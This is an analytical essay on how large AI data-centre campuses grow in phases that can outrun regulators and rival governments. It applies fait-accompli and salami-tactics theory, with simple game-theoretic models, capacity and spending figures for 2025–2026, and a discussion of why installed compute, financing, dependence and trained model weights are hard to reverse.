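# Gradual AI infrastructure build-up and faits accomplis: how it outruns oversight and how it can be detected

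## Faits accomplis, salami tactics and AI infrastructure: the basic terms

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one party takes without another's consent, expecting the other to accept the change rather than try to reverse it. Scholars of international relations use the idea mainly to explain how states take territory. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because training and running large AI systems now requires land, generators, substations and very large buildings full of specialised chips. Companies expand these sites one building at a time. A regulator, neighbouring town or rival government that would have opposed the whole project may find no single step worth opposing, and then face a site that is already running.

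It is unclear how well these terms describe the present AI build-up, because companies announce much of it, build it lawfully and want it for commercial reasons.

### Taking without asking

A thief can get a wallet from an unwilling owner in three ways. He can overpower the owner and take it (brute force), threaten the owner until the owner hands it over (coercion), or take it without asking (a fait accompli). Under coercion the owner chooses before he loses the wallet, whereas after a fait accompli it is already gone and he has to decide whether it is worth chasing the thief.

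States face the same choice of methods when they want land. *By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017), a study of how states gain territory, uses Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea as its example. Russia could have threatened to attack Ukraine unless it gave up the peninsula. Instead, Russia occupied and annexed Crimea without making that demand, gambling that Ukraine would not go to war over it. Between 1918 and 2016, Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli and only thirteen publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory. Both numbers count only gains, so they show how states that gained land usually did it, but not how often either method works. They also leave out threats made in private.

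Altman's later book, *Taking Territory* (2026), expands the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he was once a postdoctoral fellow, the book's main addition is that the order of events changed after 1945. Conquerors had often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, but challengers since then have more often seized something small and tried to avoid war. They sometimes misjudge, and Altman traces many post-1945 wars to faits accomplis that the other side refused to accept.

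The motives for seizing territory are a reason for caution about applying the idea of a fait accompli to data centres. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the material value of disputed land explains little about who seizes it. Actors more often take territory to be seen taking it, often because of military officers' career incentives. A data centre differs because its owner would want it even if nobody were watching.

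A fait accompli can happen all at once. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites Egypt's 1956 nationalisation of the Suez Canal, which was neither gradual nor coercive. Some scholars define the term more narrowly. Hastey, in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, reserves it for a unilateral change to the status quo within an ongoing dispute over who gets what. By that definition, a company that builds where nobody disputes anything has not carried out a fait accompli, however large the result.

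### One slice at a time

Salami tactics are repeated small faits accomplis, each too minor to provoke a strong response, that add up to a large gain. The usual story credits the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader of the late 1940s, who boasted of getting his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". (The credit is uncertain. The phrase may have come from one of his opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer.)

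The economist Thomas Schelling brought the idea into Cold War strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, he describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which gets no more of him wet. He wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper while arguing that it averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The tactic works because it is unclear exactly what counts as being "in the water". Schelling argued that where minor trespasses grade into major ones, an intruder can begin on a scale "too small to provoke a reaction" and grow from there. He also thought the tactic could fail, as it did in Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept building up its presence until the United States would tolerate no more.

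Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) gives the most careful definition of the term, along with a formal model of when a rival will let a small gain stand. It lists four features: a lasting rivalry, a fait accompli, a scope limited enough to avoid major retaliation, and the prospect of repeating the move. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy rather than an outcome, so a state can be pursuing them even if it never makes a second gain.

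Of the features on that list, AI construction clearly has repetition, and it also has rivalry, both among companies and between the United States and China. Consent is harder to judge because it depends on whose consent one means. A county can approve a campus that its residents oppose or that a foreign government fears, and the building is then an agreed project for the county but a fait accompli for those residents or that government.

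### What gets built, and in what order

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, "nearby" means less than 10 km apart. People in the industry often call such a group a campus.

Crews first clear and level the land. Work on power starts next because it is often the slowest part. A campus normally draws on the public grid through its own substation. Some owners also install behind-the-meter power, meaning generation on or beside the site that supplies it directly, so that they can open before the grid connection is ready. Most sites add rows of diesel generators for emergencies. The buildings go up while the power work continues. Crews then install cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat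 that this equipment usually extends outside the buildings or onto the roof.

The chips arrive near the end, along with the switches and cables that network thousands of them to work on one job. Cost is a good reason for this order. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion for servers and network. A site can therefore be cleared, roofed, wired and cooled for about a third of the money, before it can compute anything. The last stage can then move quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on where companies choose to build.

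The same paper explains why owners don't wait for a whole campus to be finished before switching on part of it. A building with power and chips can earn money while the others are still under construction. In the paper's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its value over its life. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less. The model rests on public data and many contestable assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, but it is hard to dispute that leaving a finished building idle loses money.

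Phasing also lets an owner change course, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. One would therefore expect even a builder who gave no thought to objections to build in phases, so phased construction is poor evidence of a tactic.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Three units recur in any discussion of AI capacity. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the machine. (The first is like distance and the second like speed, and people mix them up constantly.)

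Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count of chips says little. An H100-equivalent converts any stock of AI chips into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip released in 2022, that would match it. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak speed, for the 8-bit numbers it thinks most frontier training runs use, as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The conversion is then:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

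A site with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest one today, has a theoretical peak of roughly 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP per day. These figures are upper limits, because real training runs get well short of the peak and owners often split a site among many jobs.

Megawatts measure electrical power. The most important figure here is IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone, excluding cooling, lighting and power losses. To estimate a whole facility's peak demand, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. Outsiders can estimate a site's megawatts more easily than its number of chips, but megawatts alone don't determine how much computing the site can do, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

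### Scale and pace at the end of 2026

Which AI data center is largest depends on the unit of measurement. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing performance, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian trade report that relies on Epoch's data.

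The exact order is uncertain. About 80 per cent of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by far less than that. Epoch also estimates that its database covers only 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

The growth trend is more certain than the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single site, measured in computing capacity, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest site Epoch lists, by planned final power capacity, is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If that plan holds, the record for power will grow more slowly, about 1.7-fold a year from its present level.

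Selected steps at four campuses show what the growth looks like on the ground. The figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Campus | Earlier step | Next step | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 (June 2025) | 470,000 (December 2025) | 690,000 (March 2026) |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 92,000 (October 2025) | 410,000 (January 2026) | 760,000 (May 2026) |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 130,000 (September 2025) | 250,000 (December 2025) | 510,000 (May 2026) |
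| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 280,000 (October 2025) | 560,000 (April 2026) | 1,110,000 (November 2026) |

These slices are small only relative to existing capacity, so the size of the step that observers treat as ordinary grows with the total. In September 2024 the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene added more than that in the last three months of 2025, as a routine phase of one project among many.

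The largest sites are also built quickly, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from project approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. Abilene's first phase took 13 months.

Spending has kept pace. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. In June 2026 the Carnegie paper projected that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, about 2 per cent of US output, and estimated the worldwide total for data centres at almost $1 trillion.

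### Plan, opportunity and ordinary growth

The same row of buildings can result from different aims. In a planned campaign, someone has the final size in mind from the start and divides the work because the whole would meet resistance. For example, a government might want a cluster that its rival has vowed to stop, and build it in sections that each look routine. A builder who would have phased the work anyway, to start earning sooner, is not running a planned campaign.

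Opportunistic expansion doesn't require an overall plan. A builder takes one step and, because nobody stops it, takes another. Maass counts this as salami tactics too, since early successes can create ambitions that weren't there at the beginning. Among documented AI infrastructure cases, it is most likely to appear in disputes over work done before permits were granted.

Infrastructure can also grow without any intent to pre-empt anyone, and the QTS campus near Richmond, Virginia, looks like a good example. *The Third-Largest Data Center in America Is One You've Probably Never Heard Of*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which sells data on such projects, describes how QTS bought a closed memory-chip plant there out of bankruptcy in 2010 for $12 million. QTS filled the old plant slowly for most of a decade. Then demand for AI arrived, and about two-thirds of the campus's 921 megawatts has come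 online since the start of 2025, across sixteen buildings. Few people outside the industry noticed. Epoch's list, which mostly covers AI sites that opened in 2024 or later, doesn't place the campus among the largest. QTS does not name its tenants, but Cleanview found Meta and Microsoft named in the county's permits after reading 774 of them. Demand from tenants is enough to explain this growth, without any plan to pre-empt oversight.

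Real organisations can fall between these cases. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* studies territorial growth that peripheral agents began and leaders then chose to keep, usually when they thought the geopolitical risk was low. A company or ministry could acquire capacity in a similar way if a local team started a project that headquarters never ordered but then found too useful to give up.

It is hard to tell planned growth from innocent growth from outside, and observers can mistake either for the other. Schelling observed that someone testing a commitment will pretend the trespass was an accident if they meet resistance, so a planner would also claim that the growth was innocent. But Maass notes that rivals also tend to see hostile intent in moves that have more ordinary causes. Better evidence of a plan would be steps sized to fit just under a known limit, concealment that has no commercial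 purpose, or work that continues after a clear objection.

All of that evidence presupposes a limit or an objection. Where no limit has been agreed, expansion breaks no rule, and many governments invite it. The Carnegie paper, for example, urges democracies to consider fast-track reviews for data centres that meet certain conditions. Lawful growth can still narrow a government's later choices. If the plans in Epoch AI's list hold, a United States government that decided in 2029 to cap single sites at 1.5 gigawatts of IT power would find at least five already above the cap.

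## Why each small step is accepted

Once a building is finished, anyone who objects to it must make the next move. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, quotes the political scientist Oran Young's description of a fait accompli as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate". The appendix to *Salami Tactics* models the defender's choice as a small game, which can be used to work out when a defender will accept a loss.

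### A game with two moves

Maass calls the players the state and its rival, but "challenger" and "defender" are easier to keep apart. The challenger moves first. It can leave things as they are, or give something up to make a limited gain. If it makes the gain, the defender can accept the loss or retaliate. Retaliation may reverse the step or fail, and in both cases the defender loses something by retaliating. Retaliation can be military, but sanctions also count, and for AI infrastructure so would a stop-work order, a refusal to connect a site to the grid, or an export control.

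| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | Influence that the step moves from the defender to the challenger |
| c | What the step costs the challenger |
| r | What retaliation costs the defender |
| v | Probability that retaliation reverses the step |
| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger |
| x_S | Further gains that the challenger expects |
| x_R | Further losses that the defender expects |

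If the defender accepts, it loses i now and expects to lose x_R later. If it retaliates, it pays r for certain, and with probability 1 − v it suffers both losses anyway. It therefore accepts when

i + x_R < r + (1 − v)(i + x_R)

which simplifies to

r > v(i + x_R)

In words, the defender accepts when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence it expects to save.

The punishment u doesn't appear in that condition because the defender in this game gains nothing from hurting the challenger, not even a reputation for toughness with others. Reputation is a serious omission if the defender is a regulator, which may fine one builder mainly to warn the others.

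The challenger has to guess what the defender will do. If p is the probability that the defender accepts, the step is worth taking when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + x_S) > c + (1 − p)u

A challenger that is sure of acceptance (p = 1) can ignore the punishment, and the condition shrinks to i + x_S > c. Putting the two decisions together gives a range of sizes for a step that the challenger wants to take and the defender will tolerate:

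c − x_S < i < r/v − x_R

A step below the lower limit isn't worth the effort, and one above the upper limit starts a fight. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* describes an earlier model by the political scientist James Fearon that reached a similar result. When both sides know each other's strength and resolve, the rising state seizes just less than the defender would fight over. Otherwise, the defender has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, and the rising state has a reason to understate its own.

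### Ten steps that each cost the defender 1

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of a step matters. Suppose the defender loses 4 units of value by retaliating, and retaliation succeeds with probability 0.8. The challenger wants ten gains, and the defender loses 1 unit from each.

If the defender looks at one step by itself, retaliation would save it 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 but lose it 4, so it accepts the step. If the challenger takes all ten steps at once, retaliation would save the defender 0.8 × 10 = 8 and still lose it 4, so the defender fights, even though the total loss at stake is the same as when the steps come one at a time.

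A defender with some foresight will count later steps too. It resists the first step only if 0.8(1 + x_R) > 4, meaning it expects more than four others to follow. If it thinks the challenger will either stop after one step or go on to ten, resisting makes sense only if it believes the longer campaign has a probability of more than about 44 per cent (4/9), which is a lot to conclude from a single small trespass.

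Waiting for proof doesn't necessarily help. The next table shows a defender who has become certain that the challenger will take all ten steps but cannot recover the ones already taken.

| Step now in dispute | Losses still avoidable | Expected saving from retaliation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8.0 | Retaliate |
| Fourth | 7 | 5.6 | Retaliate |
| Sixth | 5 | 4.0 | Either |
| Seventh | 4 | 3.2 | Accept |
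| Tenth | 1 | 0.8 | Accept |

So a defender who needs six steps to recognise the pattern no longer has enough left to be worth fighting for. This result depends heavily on the earlier losses being irreversible. If one act of retaliation could undo all the steps as easily as one, the case for retaliating would grow stronger with each step, and even a defender who expected no more steps would fight after the sixth.

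Impatience has much the same effect as ignorance. Suppose the defender knows that nine more steps are coming, but gives a loss one step away only three-quarters of the weight of a loss today, a loss two steps away three-quarters of that, and so on. The nine future losses then add up to about 2.8. Retaliating against the first step would save about 3.0 in expectation, which is still less than 4, so the defender accepts the step despite knowing what will follow. An official who expects to leave office before the later steps arrive may discount them even more steeply.

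Maass's formula also makes the generous assumption that successful retaliation reverses the present step and prevents the later ones. If it reversed only the present step, the future losses would happen whatever the defender did, so they would cancel out and the condition for acceptance would become r > vi. In the example, the defender would then accept all ten steps, however clearly it foresaw them. A planning authority is in roughly this position if it can refuse the building under review but cannot cap the whole site.

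### Maass's five conditions, applied to compute

Maass combines the two players' decisions by eliminating i, which leaves

r > v(c + x_R − x_S)

From this he takes five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliation is costly, reversal is unlikely, the step is cheap, the defender has little fear of further steps, and the challenger expects further gains. The inequality shows the direction of each effect more reliably than it predicts a given case, because it can hold even when the defender would resist. With c at 1 and both sides expecting six more steps, the ten-step example satisfies it easily (4 against 0.8), yet the defender fights because 4 is less than 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

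Costly retaliation is probably the condition that AI infrastructure meets most clearly. A local government that stops a data centre may lose tax revenue and later phases of the investment, and it may have to defend its decision in court. Owners may fight hard because delay is expensive for them. Between nuclear-armed states, sabotaging a rival's cluster could lead to war. Maass adds that challengers have good reason to make retaliation riskier themselves, by threatening to hit back or by declaring the disputed gain a core interest.

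*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) reaches a similar result with a different game, in which a player who issues a challenge is committed to starting a conflict unless the opponent concedes. Making conflict more damaging makes both players more aggressive, because challenges become more worthwhile. A defender who tries to keep the peace by making any clash disastrous may therefore encourage small trespasses.

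The second condition, difficult reversal, can make slicing unnecessary. If v falls below 0.4 in the example, the defender accepts all ten steps even when they come at once. Challengers therefore hurry to consolidate what they have taken. Maass also gives a psychological reason to hurry. Leaders who have just suffered a loss tend to keep comparing their position with what they had before, which inclines them to reject the new situation. How well compute meets this condition depends on what counts as reversal, since an owner can switch chips off far more easily than a government can get a campus dismantled.

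AI construction may meet the third condition even though a large campus costs tens of billions of dollars, far more than most land grabs. The cost c must be weighed against gains, and tenants pay for computing whether or not the site also gives its owner or its government a strategic advantage. For a state that wants more compute than its rival, private companies may carry nearly the whole cost. Maass notes that challengers like to rely on sympathetic private actors for this reason. Dividing the work into steps adds little expense, because builders already construct large sites in phases.

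Low fear of further steps fits AI build-up much less well. A challenger who wants to keep x_R down presents each gain as legitimate and final, gives doves on the other side arguments for accepting it, and may also blame a third party. A data-centre owner could do something similar by applying for one building without mentioning the next five. But large AI projects are often conspicuous from the start. For example, Epoch AI can list the planned final capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin well before the owner is due to finish it. On Maass's account, such publicity should make early resistance more likely. If governments accept the first buildings anyway, it is probably not because they expected only one.

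The prospect of more gains is almost always present, which limits what an observer can learn from it. Land, a substation and a trained workforce make the next building easier, and any growing company expects to want another. Maass says that even a failed step can help the challenger by revealing what the defender cares about. A company that is denied a permit might likewise learn where to apply next.

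The last two conditions are also in tension. Frequent, brazen steps suggest unlimited aims, which makes the defender more likely to sacrifice. The challenger does best when it expects many more gains and the defender expects few. Announcing the full plan removes that difference in expectations, so a government or company that depended on salami tactics would normally avoid it.

### Florida, Georgia and Ukraine

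Maass illustrates the game with two cases. In the first, the United States took Florida from Spain in pieces. President James Madison sent an agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida in 1810. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison announced the annexation of the district a month later. The United States took Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine, officially exceeding his orders, and Spain ceded the whole territory in 1819.

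All five conditions were present. Spain had just come through a civil war and was losing its hold on South America, so war with the United States threatened the rest of its empire. At a conference in October 1818, the European powers agreed to deny Spain military aid. Jackson's campaign left Spain little territory from which to reverse the American gains. The steps had also required few resources, and one attempt on East Florida began with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. American presidents blamed renegades or claimed self-defence, and Spain eventually settled for a treaty that set a firm boundary with its Mexican territory. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that treaty, told the American minister to Mexico to ask about moving the border further into Texas.

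The second case covers Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In 2008, Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but it did little else. Crimea in 2014 was different because Russia's leaders could expect sanctions. Maass explains it with a second version of the game, in which the challenger expects retaliation (p = 0) and still acts because

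(1 − v)(i + x_S) > c + u

Here the low chance of reversal matters most. Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Crimea stayed under Russian control. Maass thinks Putin probably expected a lower cost, since oil prices had not yet fallen when Russia annexed Crimea. Regulators can run into the same problem when they fine a builder but leave the data centre running. If v is zero and the expected revenue exceeds the cost of building plus the fine, the builder can treat the fine as another expense and still expect a profit.

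These cases show that the game can help organise a complicated history, but they are weak evidence that it predicts anything. Maass chose them because they closely fit his conditions, and he describes them as initial support. They vary widely in century, region and type of government, so the pattern isn't peculiar to nuclear powers or autocracies. But he doesn't compare them with cases where the conditions held and nobody moved, or where a defender resisted the first slice. He also doesn't measure r, v or x_R independently of the outcome. This matters because once a defender has accepted a loss, a historian can nearly always find reasons why fighting would have been damaging.

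Maass also published before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which showed that a challenger that has made a series of limited gains may later attempt a much larger one.

### Acting instead of bargaining

Maass's game has no stage at which the challenger can ask for what it wants. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar built a game with such a stage in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) and found two reasons why a dissatisfied state might skip or abandon negotiation.

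One reason is uncertainty about costs. A satisfied state that misjudges how much conflict would cost its opponent may offer too little. The opponent can then accept the offer, go to war, or take a limited piece and see whether the other side will fight to get it back.

The other reason is the advantage of moving first. Negotiation would give the defender time and warning. Jackson describes this as a commitment problem, in which the challenger doesn't believe the defender will refrain from military preparations that would block the move or make it harder. Even a sincere promise is hard to trust, because the defender would have a strong reason to break it once talks began.

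Uncertainty fits publicly announced construction better than the advantage of moving first does, because a company that publishes its plans loses the surprise that moving first requires. But publication doesn't reveal how much a county or ministry would give up to stop the work, or whether the company would really go elsewhere if it met resistance. Starting construction is one way to find out. The advantage of moving first fits undeclared sites and work that a builder starts before a permit arrives.

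Announced projects might keep some of that advantage if they move fast enough, because warning only helps a defender who can act on it. If an agency needs three years to write and defend a new rule, a two-year project can be finished first even if it is public from the start. A company could outpace the agency simply by building as fast as its customers want.

Neither Tarar nor Maass lets a step change the balance of power directly. In his dissertation, Hastey criticises Tarar for holding that balance fixed, and proposes a model in which power shifts while the rising state has the option of a fait accompli. That option makes preventive war by the declining state more likely, because it makes continued bargaining less attractive to that state. Hastey also reports Colin Krainin's finding that slow, persistent shifts can be enough to make a declining state attack. Earlier models had suggested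 that gradual change was safer because it gave the declining side time to adjust.

Krainin modeled power as changing by a multiple at each stage instead of by a fixed amount. The capacity of the largest AI site has also grown by multiples, although nobody knows how compute translates into national power. If the link is at all strong, a rival government could add up the steps and respond well before the last one, even though each step had looked tolerable.

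### When the defender also gains

Maass assumes a lasting rivalry in which one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a reasonable starting point for competition between the United States and China, at least where their governments treat compute as a source of military or economic power, but it poorly describes the relationship between a county that wants a larger tax base and a company that wants customers.

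The builder's half of the game depends more on rivalry than the defender's half does. A company that wants only revenue will build when its expected revenue exceeds its costs, whether or not anyone else loses influence. The defender's half includes only what the defender stands to lose and how burdensome resisting would be, so it can apply even if the builder never considered the defender. A purely commercial builder can therefore leave a regulator with the same unappealing choice as a builder that deliberately creates a fait accompli.

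But the defender's half also needs changing if the defender benefits from the building. Let b stand for the present and future benefits it would receive, such as taxes, jobs or access to computing, and assume that successful retaliation would forfeit them. The condition for acceptance becomes

r > v(i + x_R − b)

In the ten-step example, suppose each step still causes the defender a loss of 1 but also brings it a benefit of 0.6. Its net loss from all ten steps is 4, of which retaliation would prevent only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The defender now accepts the whole project at once, so the builder gains nothing by splitting it into steps. If each step brings the defender more than 1, it benefits from the project overall. The right-hand side is then negative, and the defender would accept even if it could stop the work at no loss to itself.

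Benefits and losses often go to different people, which the two-player game leaves out. The condition therefore differs for each party. A county that collects the taxes might be able to stop the work easily but have little wish to, while residents who want it stopped face high legal costs and poor odds. The project can then go ahead because the party able to refuse it doesn't bear the loss, and splitting the project into smaller pieces may play no part.

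Timing can also complicate consent. If the first buildings bring large benefits and the later ones mostly strain the water supply or the grid, a regulator could welcome the early steps and later regret the total, when stopping may have become harder. This would look like salami tactics in hindsight, even if the builder had described every phase honestly at the outset.

Analysts have stretched the concept of a fait accompli before, with mixed results. One article in War on the Rocks criticises American defence planners for applying the term to several warfighting strategies that don't fit it. Another argues that the concept describes most states' behaviour in cyberspace better than coercion does, "albeit still imperfectly". So the term can apply beyond territory, but it shouldn't be used for every large change that somebody dislikes.

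For a particular data centre, an investigator can compare the authority's response to one building with its likely response to the whole campus. If the authority knowingly approved the full plan at the start, the small size of each phase can't explain why it accepted the project. If it would have refused the campus but allowed the buildings one by one, Maass's condition applies at least partly, whether or not the builder planned it that way. Permit files and minutes of early meetings could help to settle which case applies.

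## What makes installed AI capacity hard to reverse

The ten-step example above assumed that the defender could not recover what it had already lost. How far that holds for AI depends on what counts as undoing a build-up. An owner can stop a data centre's chips within hours. It is much harder to put everyone back where they would have been if nobody had built the site, and some of what a site produces cannot be undone.

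Installed AI capacity is hard to reverse because of the physical plant, the money committed to it, the people who depend on it, and the models and knowledge it has produced. These obstacles build up at different times. A half-finished campus may have a substation and a large debt, but it has no users yet and no models have been trained there.

### Buildings, substations and turbines

Because power usually takes longest to arrange, an owner often commits to far more of it than the first chips need. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, took two loans from the country's National Infrastructure Fund in November 2026. One will pay for chips that draw about 25 megawatts. The larger loan will pay for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could support up to 1 gigawatt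 of computing, forty times as much. Nobody has to install chips to use the other 975 megawatts, but the power for them would already be arranged.

A site's owner would keep the same head start even after a successful reversal. If a government had every chip removed from a finished American campus but left the buildings and the power in place, the owner could restart without the usual 24 months between approval and the first running chips. At Stargate Abilene's pace, the site could have 100,000 chips running again in about half a year.

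Power equipment is less of an obstacle to reversal than it looks, because it has other uses. Two Emirati state-backed utilities are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, near Abu Dhabi, to supply data centres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) puts the plant's financing at $980 million. If the data centres closed, the plant could supply homes and factories instead, so a government wouldn't need to demolish it to reverse the AI build-up. However, repurposing a plant wouldn't help a town that objects to the turbine exhaust or the buildings themselves.

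An attacker can disable installed AI capacity much faster than a regulator can reverse it. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. More than six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators.

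### Money already committed

Money makes a project harder to stop because an owner deciding whether to continue compares future income with the costs still to come, and ignores what it has already spent. Epoch AI's split of $12 billion per gigawatt for the site and $26 billion for the hardware shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the owner of a 1-gigawatt project expects the site to earn $45 billion over its life, after running costs, and could resell the installed chips for $10 billion. (Both of those figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting and any resale value in the buildings.)

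| Stage | Cost or resale value at stake | Fall in expected income that would stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built | $38 billion | More than $7 billion |
| Buildings and power complete | $26 billion | More than $19 billion |
| Chips installed | $10 billion | More than $35 billion |

A tax or safety rule that reduced the site's lifetime income by $10 billion would therefore prevent the project if it came before construction, but once the site was built, the owner would bear the loss and keep operating. To make the owner close a running site, the government would have to impose a burden five times as large.

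Borrowing and contracts spread the loss from delaying or stopping a project to other people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that owners often have to secure funding in advance, so delay adds compounding interest and can make a deal collapse. They also expect operators to sign longer contracts with chip designers, which could fix delivery dates and leave chips in warehouses while a site waits for power. Customers can also commit before a site opens. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the campus's first 100 megawatts. Humain had been building there, in Neom's industrial city of Oxagon, for only six weeks, and the site won't start operating until late 2027. The agreement may not be strongly binding, but blocking the campus next year would now disrupt Nebius's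 plans too.

But these losses are all financial, and a government that wants a site closed can compensate whoever bears them. It may even owe much of the money to itself. For example, a Saudi state fund is lending to Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Private debt is harder to deal with, but default doesn't necessarily close a site. A lender that takes over a working data centre will usually want to sell it to someone who will run it. QTS, for example, bought its Virginia plant out of another company's bankruptcy.

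### Taxes, users and agencies

Political dependence also grows in stages. Construction brings temporary work, the finished site brings taxes, and eventually customers and public agencies reorganise their work around the service. The early stages create less dependence than one might expect. The Brookings researchers list limited job creation among the reasons American communities object to data centres. They also report that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support and that some counties already have them. Some governors are turning to taxes on the energy that data centres use. Such a tax may begin as a response to complaints, but a state that comes to rely on the revenue has a reason to keep the sites open.

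AI can become even harder to remove once people rely on it. Microsoft estimates that 73.3 per cent of the UAE's working-age population uses AI, according to the head of Core42, a cloud company owned by the Emirati AI group G42, in Gulf News' promotional feature *Pioneering AI*. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and OpenAI. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), a report in Polish, describes plans to use OpenAI's platform to coordinate drilling, transport and sales. ADNOC expects field plans that could once take months to take hours. If this works, ADNOC will presumably move the people who made those plans to other jobs, and returning to the old method could then take longer than adopting AI did.

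But ADNOC would depend on the service, which needn't come from a particular building. A critic of the American deals with the Gulf argues in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology policy, that programmers can often switch a program from one AI model to another by changing a few lines of code. He is probably right about a simple chatbot. A system that engineers have connected to decades of geological records would take much longer to replace, although even that system could run on chips in another country. A legal requirement to keep data in the country turns dependence on a service into dependence on local buildings. The Core42 executive cites this kind of local control as a reason to use his company.

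### Models that outlive the site

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, usually called its weights. ADNOC already has a language model with 70 billion of them. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model can occupy a large cluster for weeks, but running it takes a small fraction of the chips.

The results of training can leave the site soon after training ends. The developer copies the weights to other data centres to serve customers, so closing the original site does not affect the model. Its engineers learn which methods worked, and some of them publish that knowledge or take it to another employer. If the developer has released the weights publicly, nobody can recall them, and a thief who obtains a copy of unreleased weights can make that copy impossible to recover as well.

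Installed AI capacity can sometimes be reversed. A company that holds every copy of a model can delete it, and knowing how to train a larger one is of little use without the chips. Models also fall behind newer ones, which matters a lot in a commercial race but less to a regulator worried about one specific dangerous ability, since a model keeps that ability even when it is outdated.

This obstacle appears late and quite suddenly. A campus without chips has produced no models, however much of it has been built. A regulator who wants to prevent a particular model from existing has to act before its training run finishes, which could be only a few months after the chips are switched on.

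### Two older theories of lock-in

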